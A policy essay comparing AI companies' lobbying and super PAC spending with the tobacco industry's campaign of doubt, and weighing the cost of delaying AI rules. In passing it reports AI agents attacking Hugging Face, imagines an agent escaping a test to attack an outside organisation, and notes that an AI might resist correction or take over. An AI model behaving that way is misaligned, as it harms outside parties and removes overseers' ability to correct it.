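Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and it has fought Anthropic over limits on selling them abroad. When Anthropic described chip smuggling in 2025, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Later that year Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so companies that quarrel in public may still profit from each other's success.

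The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz comes closest to denying the danger. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He may well believe this, and he argued it under his own name. The firm also invests in OpenAI, whose leaders say nearly the opposite.

The closest thing to a joint position is a voluntary accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 by the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

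In the accord, as in the Frank Statement of 1954, companies ask the public to trust them to manage a danger they profit from. But the cigarette makers used their joint statement to say the danger was unproven. The AI accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law, and Amodei said at the White House that the technology has "very real risks".

### The political money

Most of the political money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development. Public First Action, a non-profit that funds three super PACs, started a few months later to counter it.

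The table gives the largest known sums. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports the donations to Leading the Future. Anthropic's figure comes from its own announcement, and *The New York Times* reported Meta's spending plans in February 2026.

| Group | Known money | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders; $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | One national framework instead of separate state laws |
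| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic, half in February 2026 and half in July | Safety rules, and no override of state laws without a strong federal standard |
| Meta's committees | $65 million planned for 2026 | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |

The total for Leading the Future is uncertain. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) also cites federal filings but puts the same donors' contributions at $125 million.

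The gap between public statements and political spending is widest at OpenAI. Brockman signed the September accord and called for binding limits in November, yet he helped fund Leading the Future, a group that backs candidates opposed to "heavy-handed" regulation. OpenAI says the donation was personal. Leading the Future says it wants a "strong, responsible" national framework, so a donor who prefers federal rules to state ones could support both the group and binding limits. *The New York Times* reported in September that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. They may have changed their minds after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, or the donations may have become embarrassing.

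Anthropic's money raises a smaller question of the same kind. Anthropic says that Public First Action cannot use the company's $40 million to influence elections. But a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action has passed $24.3 million to its super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* notes that Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

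The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026. Bores had written the state's AI safety law, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By mid-June, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him, and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' final spending on the race at $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending that year.

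Bores lost the primary on 23 June. His side seems to have spent more than Leading the Future did, so the result is poor evidence that AI money can buy an election. He had warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, but said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Both networks then grew cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and its network still held $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A researcher at Public Citizen thinks the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes AI. It also makes sense to spend on primaries in safe seats, because the primary winner usually wins the general election.

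### What the advertisements say

The Tobacco Institute paid for advertisements saying that the question about smoking was still open. The AI networks' advertisements rarely discuss the science of AI risk, and many do not discuss AI at all. Among the more than 300 online video campaigns that Koltai analysed, Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs likewise praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience.

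When Leading the Future does argue about AI, it talks about red tape, jobs and China. In November 2025 its leaders said Bores's bill would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, has run social media advertisements calling for a single national standard. These arguments may be wrong, but someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still agree with them.

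The spending could still delay action without creating doubt about risk. A state legislator who saw a committee spend $7.6 million against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, even if the advertisements never mentioned Bores's bill.

One accusation does recall the tobacco industry's use of intermediaries. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about Leading the Future's two main super PACs. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes the allegation that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which hid who was making the advertisements. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's questions. If the complaint is right, the public cannot see which firms made the advertisements, but it can see the super PACs' main donors, whereas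 it could not see who funded the scientists in Project Whitecoat.

### Overriding state law

The main legislative dispute is over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block state enforcement that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

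A Senate draft from September offers more in exchange for overriding state laws. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the most supportive of that month's talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Amodei has called federal pre-emption "too blunt".

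There are good reasons to want one national law. A model released in one state is available in all of them, and a small developer would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. But Congress could replace the state laws with something weaker, as it did with cigarettes.

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, adopted a rule requiring cigarette packets and advertisements to warn that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress stopped the rule from taking effect. Its 1965 law required only a mild warning on packets, which the tobacco companies had lobbied for. The law also barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969, and states from requiring any other health statement on packets.

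The expiry date gave regulators another chance, and as it approached they proposed stronger warnings and a ban on broadcast advertising. Congress responded with a law that strengthened the warning on packets and banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio. But the law also widened the override, so states could no longer regulate cigarette advertising on health grounds.

The override that came with the weak label blocked stronger state rules and, later, some claims by people who had fallen ill. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that smokers could not sue on the grounds that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, though they could still sue for fraud and conspiracy.

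An AI law would repeat this mistake if it required little more than a published safety plan and barred states from requiring anything else. The Senate draft might not, because a federal power to block models would be stronger than anything in California's SB 53. The House draft's three-year limit also offers some protection, although the tobacco companies won a wider override when their first one expired. Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by setting a federal minimum and letting states exceed it, but then companies would not get the single set of rules they want.

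### What companies tell regulators

Companies can also influence rules through the evidence they submit to federal agencies. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They wanted to know whether businesses flood agencies with technical material that nobody else can check.

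Tran and colleagues found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations, which typically speak for businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. The researchers suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

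They also say the thin evidence conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they think may be a delaying tactic. Their count cannot support that, because it covers every business that commented, not only frontier AI companies, and does not record whether a comment favoured or opposed a rule. They also removed reports attached to the comments, where a company might put much of its evidence.

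An earlier study they cite used a better comparison for this purpose. It found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed. Researchers could repeat the study for AI by sorting the same comments by position.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that governments could slow it down. This was a milder demand than an immediate pause. The employees made their request publicly about six weeks before Amodei, their best-known ally among the chief executives, whose September essay echoed the letter's title.

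Tobacco company employees are not known to have made a collective appeal of this kind. Those who spoke out did so individually, usually after they had left. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, researchers at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made them withdraw a paper on the finding and closed their laboratory in 1984. Confidentiality agreements kept them quiet until they testified to Congress in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, said on television in 1996 that the company knew nicotine was addictive. The company had already sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and said he was not telling the truth.

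Part of the difference is probably cultural. Technology workers often sign open letters, and an AI researcher who loses a job can easily find another. The letter also shows only what its signatories believe, and they may be wrong about the danger. But AI companies would find it very hard to maintain a joint denial when so many of their staff are willing to contradict it in public.

### Can a divided industry still delay action?

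On one reading of this evidence, the split defeats the analogy with tobacco. Competitors would immediately contradict any company that called AI harmless. A legislator who wanted to regulate AI could quote Anthropic or OpenAI, whereas a legislator who wanted to regulate cigarettes in 1965 could quote the Surgeon General but no cigarette company.

On the other reading, a few well-funded opponents are enough to block a law, because a bill fails if it loses at any stage. Suppose a bill has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then be signed by the president, and has an 80% chance at each of these five stages. Its overall chance is about 33%. If opponents cut the chance at one stage to 40%, the overall chance falls to about 16%. To bring it back to 33%, supporters would have to raise the chance at each of the other four stages to about 95%.

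Doubt about AI risk has powerful supporters in Washington, even though the leading developers do not promote it. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that a group Sacks backs planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to oppose.

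The second reading better explains why warnings from three of the leading companies have produced no federal law. But it does not show that political money caused the delay. Trump might have opposed new rules without that money, and members of Congress disagree about AI for reasons of their own. Leading the Future has not achieved its main aim either, which is a national law that replaces the states' rules. The deadlock that has stopped federal safety rules has also left the laws of California and New York in force.

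## What delay costs

The stalemate over AI legislation had lasted a few months by December 2026. The dispute over smoking lasted decades and left a long record of what people believed, how much they smoked and how many of them died. It is much harder to say how much of that the tobacco companies caused.

### Belief, smoking and deaths

Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*, report that 90% of the Americans Gallup asked in June 1954 had heard or read that smoking may cause lung cancer, but only 39% thought it did. Belief reached 50% in the summer of 1957 and stayed near that level for five years while the evidence grew stronger. It was 47% in June 1962 and rose to 62% in March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report.

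Another pollster, Harris, included the answer that science had not yet been able to tell how smoking and lung cancer were related, which was very close to the industry's message. In January 1965, a year after the report, 39% of people chose that answer, and 27% still did in March 1969.

Smoking changed more slowly than beliefs about it. The table combines Gallup's results with the number of cigarettes smoked per adult, including non-smokers, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Consumption Data*.

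| Year | Thought smoking causes lung cancer | Cigarettes per adult | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 39% | 3,546 | The companies publish the Frank Statement |
| 1964 | 62% | 4,194 | The Surgeon General's report appears |
| 1971 | 71% | 4,037 | Cigarette advertising ends on radio and television |
| 1981 | 83% | 3,836 | Total consumption peaks at 640 billion cigarettes |
| 1990 | 94% | 2,834 | Two years earlier, a smoking ban began on short domestic flights |
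| 1999 | 92% | 2,101 | The first full year after the Master Settlement Agreement |

Annual cigarette consumption per adult in the United States peaked at 4,345 in 1963, or about 12 a day. Ten years later it was still 4,148, although every packet had carried a warning since 1966. By 2004 it had fallen to 1,814. Congress did not give a federal agency broad authority over tobacco products until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

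*The Health Consequences of Smoking* (U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, 2014) estimates that smoking caused 20.8 million premature deaths in the United States between 1965 and 2014, including nearly 2.5 million non-smokers exposed to other people's smoke. *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-Related Premature Deaths* estimates 17.7 million for 1964 to 2012. The first estimate is higher mostly because it also counts deaths from secondhand smoke, house fires, and causes related to pregnancy and birth. Without those deaths, it is about 18.2 million.

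The second study also estimates that tobacco control prevented 8.0 million premature deaths, with a plausible range of 7.4 to 8.3 million. Each person saved gained 19.6 years of life on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago*. In its first decade, tobacco control prevented only 11% of the premature deaths expected without it, compared with 48% between 2004 and 2012.

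*State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections* reports that deaths from smoking fall about 16 years after smoking does. This lag partly explains the slow start, and it also hides the harm done by waiting. A politician who blocked a tobacco law in 1955 would have seen little difference in the death figures until about 1971.

### How much of the delay the companies caused

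None of these estimates isolates the effect of manufactured doubt. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, describes the nearest attempt, by the economist Kenneth Warner. He projected how many people in each generation would have smoked if nobody had campaigned against smoking. Among men born in the 1950s, for example, 38% smoked in 1985, compared with a projected 66%. For the whole population, Warner estimated that there were 56 million smokers in 1985 and that there would have been 91 million without the campaigns.

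Warner's gap of 35 million is the net effect of information for and against smoking, because the calculation counts the industry's reaction as part of the changing environment. If the companies had admitted the danger in 1954, the gap might have been larger, but the method cannot measure by how much. According to the chapter, the projections also need so many assumptions that their general direction is more reliable than their exact size.

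Smoking rates in the 1950s suggest that information about the risks, and therefore doubt about them, affected how much people smoked. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by almost 9% between 1952 and 1954, as news of the cancer studies spread, but passed its 1952 level again in 1958. The industry's reassurances may have brought smokers back. The new filter cigarettes, which also reassured smokers, may have contributed too, or people may have got used to the bad news.

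The second episode began in 1967, when broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had to carry anti-smoking announcements too. Consumption per adult fell by 7% between 1966 and 1970. When broadcast cigarette advertising ended in 1971, most of the announcements ended too, and consumption rose by 4% in the next three years. States were also raising cigarette taxes, which could explain part of the fall, but they were still raising them in 1971 and 1972, when smoking was increasing again.

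Other causes of delay, such as addiction, would have existed even if the companies had been honest. By 1990 nearly everybody accepted that smoking causes lung cancer, yet Americans still smoked 525 billion cigarettes that year. Addiction and doubt also reinforced each other, since a smoker who finds it painful to stop will welcome a reason to wait for more research.

Governments had their own reasons to act slowly. The federal tax of 8 cents a packet brought the Treasury roughly $2 billion from cigarettes in 1963. The federal government also propped up the price farmers got for tobacco, and members of Congress from tobacco states had constituents to protect regardless of the scientific evidence.

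Smoking was also normal. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* notes that Presidents Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Johnson smoked, as did 47% of adults in 1954. In 1922, one writer thought it more reasonable to be suspicious of "the abstainer", according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*.

Price may have mattered more than belief once most people accepted the danger. Consumption per adult fell by 6.7% in 1983, after Congress had doubled the federal tax to 16 cents (The Spokesman-Review dates the change to 1982). It fell by 7.6% in 1999, the largest drop since 1932, after the companies had raised prices to pay for their settlement with the states. Blizzard, in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, thinks one could argue that restricting the industry's marketing and where people may smoke achieved more than education did. But these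 measures needed legislators' votes, and legislators are less likely to vote for them if they believe the science is unsettled.

It is hard to find a country without the industry's campaign to use as a comparison. In Canada, belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 38% in 1954 to 54% in 1963, almost exactly as it did in the United States. But Canadians saw much of the same media, and their own cigarette makers had the same interests. In Britain, a 1960 government survey found that most people knew of the link, according to *Medicine and the Public*. Two years later, a public relations firm was still advising the health ministry's publicity group that the first job was to convince people of the danger. British companies had also been disputing the evidence.

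The campaign's share of the delay therefore remains unknown. It was probably small in the first few years, when much of the doubt was honest, and larger after 1964. It is easiest to see in legislation, because the companies lobbied for the weak label and got it. If manufactured doubt caused only 5% of the premature deaths since 1965, that would still be about a million Americans.

### The same delay on a shorter clock

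AI may leave much less time for argument than tobacco did. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of their California report in March 2025 and the final version in June. They write that in those three months, evidence grew that AI could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of AI. They also found that some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought harm to society as a whole could come within months.

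Forecasts from late 2026 are still far apart, partly because they concern different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | An AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks we expect of an ordinary person | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
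| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |

Christiano made his forecast in a November lecture, which Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Legg's forecast comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported Hassabis's view in October. Erdil gave both of his estimates in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

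Only Christiano forecasts a catastrophe. Somebody could accept the other rows and still think a takeover unlikely, because a very capable AI might do what people want. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon. Erdil is the most sceptical of the four about speed, but a 20% chance of such a change in about two years is still a reason to prepare for it.

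Suppose one danger takes forty years to develop and another takes three, after which it is too late to respond. If an argument about the evidence delays the response to each by two years, it uses up 5% of the time for the first and leaves 38 years. For the second, it uses up 67% and leaves one year.

Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and get it working. That is not especially slow, since California took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing the milder SB 53. The government has plenty of time if 38 years are left, but if only one year is left, it finishes six months too late. If the argument had lasted only one year, the government would have finished in time in both cases.

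With smoking, each year of delay did roughly as much damage as the one before, so ending the dispute a year earlier would always have saved lives. When a danger has a deadline, a delay may do no harm until it runs slightly past that deadline, and then the loss may be total. A company that wanted to prevent regulation would also have an easier job than the tobacco companies, which had to keep their "holding strategy" going for decades. If the deadline were three years away, it would be enough to prolong one dispute about test results until the next legislative session.

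Erdil's median forecast leaves about 14 years, and a two-year delay would use up only a seventh of them. The comparison therefore shows that people who disagree about timing should also disagree about how long governments can safely argue, not that AI is an emergency.

### The case for acting early, and the case against

Smokers who delay quitting can still avoid some of the harm. Those who quit by age 40 avoid about 90% of the loss of life that smoking causes, and those who quit at about 60 still avoid 40%. Governments could also correct a bad decision, as Congress did when it followed the weak label with an advertising ban and a higher tax.

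Some harms from AI build up person by person in the same way. If chatbots give bad medical advice or help fraudsters, a law that comes two years late is too late for the people harmed in those two years, but it still protects people after that. Losing control of a very capable AI may be impossible to recover from, because the AI could resist attempts to correct it. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when a mistake would be permanent.

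Acting early can also produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a history of ozone research in which scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

Bommasani and colleagues find a further reason against delay in the history of the internet. Its designers built the first networks for a small group of users who trusted each other. By 1976 researchers were warning about security, and in 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and got into 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to replace, and it became harder to replace as more people and companies came to depend on it.

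That example can also support waiting. If early choices are hard to undo, a bad early rule may last as long as a bad design. The AI bills of 2024 relied heavily on the computing power used to train a model to judge how dangerous it might be. Within months, companies were greatly improving models by using more computing power to answer questions, which a threshold based on training would not count. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules whose thresholds officials can update or replace.

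Delaying a product also does more harm when the product does a lot of good. If the warnings about cigarettes had been a false alarm, acting on them in 1954 would have cost the companies money and deprived smokers of some pleasure, but it would have harmed hardly anyone's health. AI, by contrast, may speed up medical research. If it would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a pause that delayed the treatment by six months would result in 50,000 preventable deaths. Those deaths would be hard to notice because nobody could identify the patients the treatment would have saved.

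False alarms also damage credibility. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, many people will say Christiano was wrong, although a high risk is not a certainty. They may then ignore the next warning, even if the evidence for it is better.

These downsides depend on the precaution. A requirement to report incidents is a small burden and easy to repeal. A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor is a larger burden, but it ends automatically. The argument from irreversibility supports these two much better than a long halt in one country, which could itself do irreversible damage if a less careful country used the time to get ahead.

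The case for early action also depends on whether loss of control would come with a warning. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a warning, which would let people correct mistakes as they did with smoking. If Christiano is right that the danger is close, governments may not have time to wait for a clearer warning.

### Delay without a campaign

A response can come too late even if nobody manufactures doubt. Suppose a company finds signs of dangerous behaviour in a new model. Its staff spend two months repeating the tests because the first ones were flawed. Outside evaluators need three months to get access and check the results. Other researchers then argue for four months about whether the tests were realistic, and a legislature takes six more to hold hearings and pass a bill. Everyone has been honest and fairly quick, but 15 months have passed, or 42% of a three-year process.

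The July attack on Hugging Face followed a similar course. Nobody denied that it had happened, but experts disagreed about what it meant, and by early December there was still no new federal law. Political spending and the president's hostility to such laws may have contributed to the delay, but the experts' disagreement looks sincere and would have slowed lawmakers anyway. AI researchers' answers to the survey varied widely, which suggests that experts will disagree about later incidents too.

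Exposing dishonest companies would therefore remove only part of the delay. Governments could save more time by deciding before the next incident which results would trigger which response. For example, if an agent escapes from a test and attacks an outside organisation, a law could require its developer to suspend similar tests until an independent evaluator has checked the safeguards. The suspension would not have to wait for experts to agree on what the escape meant.
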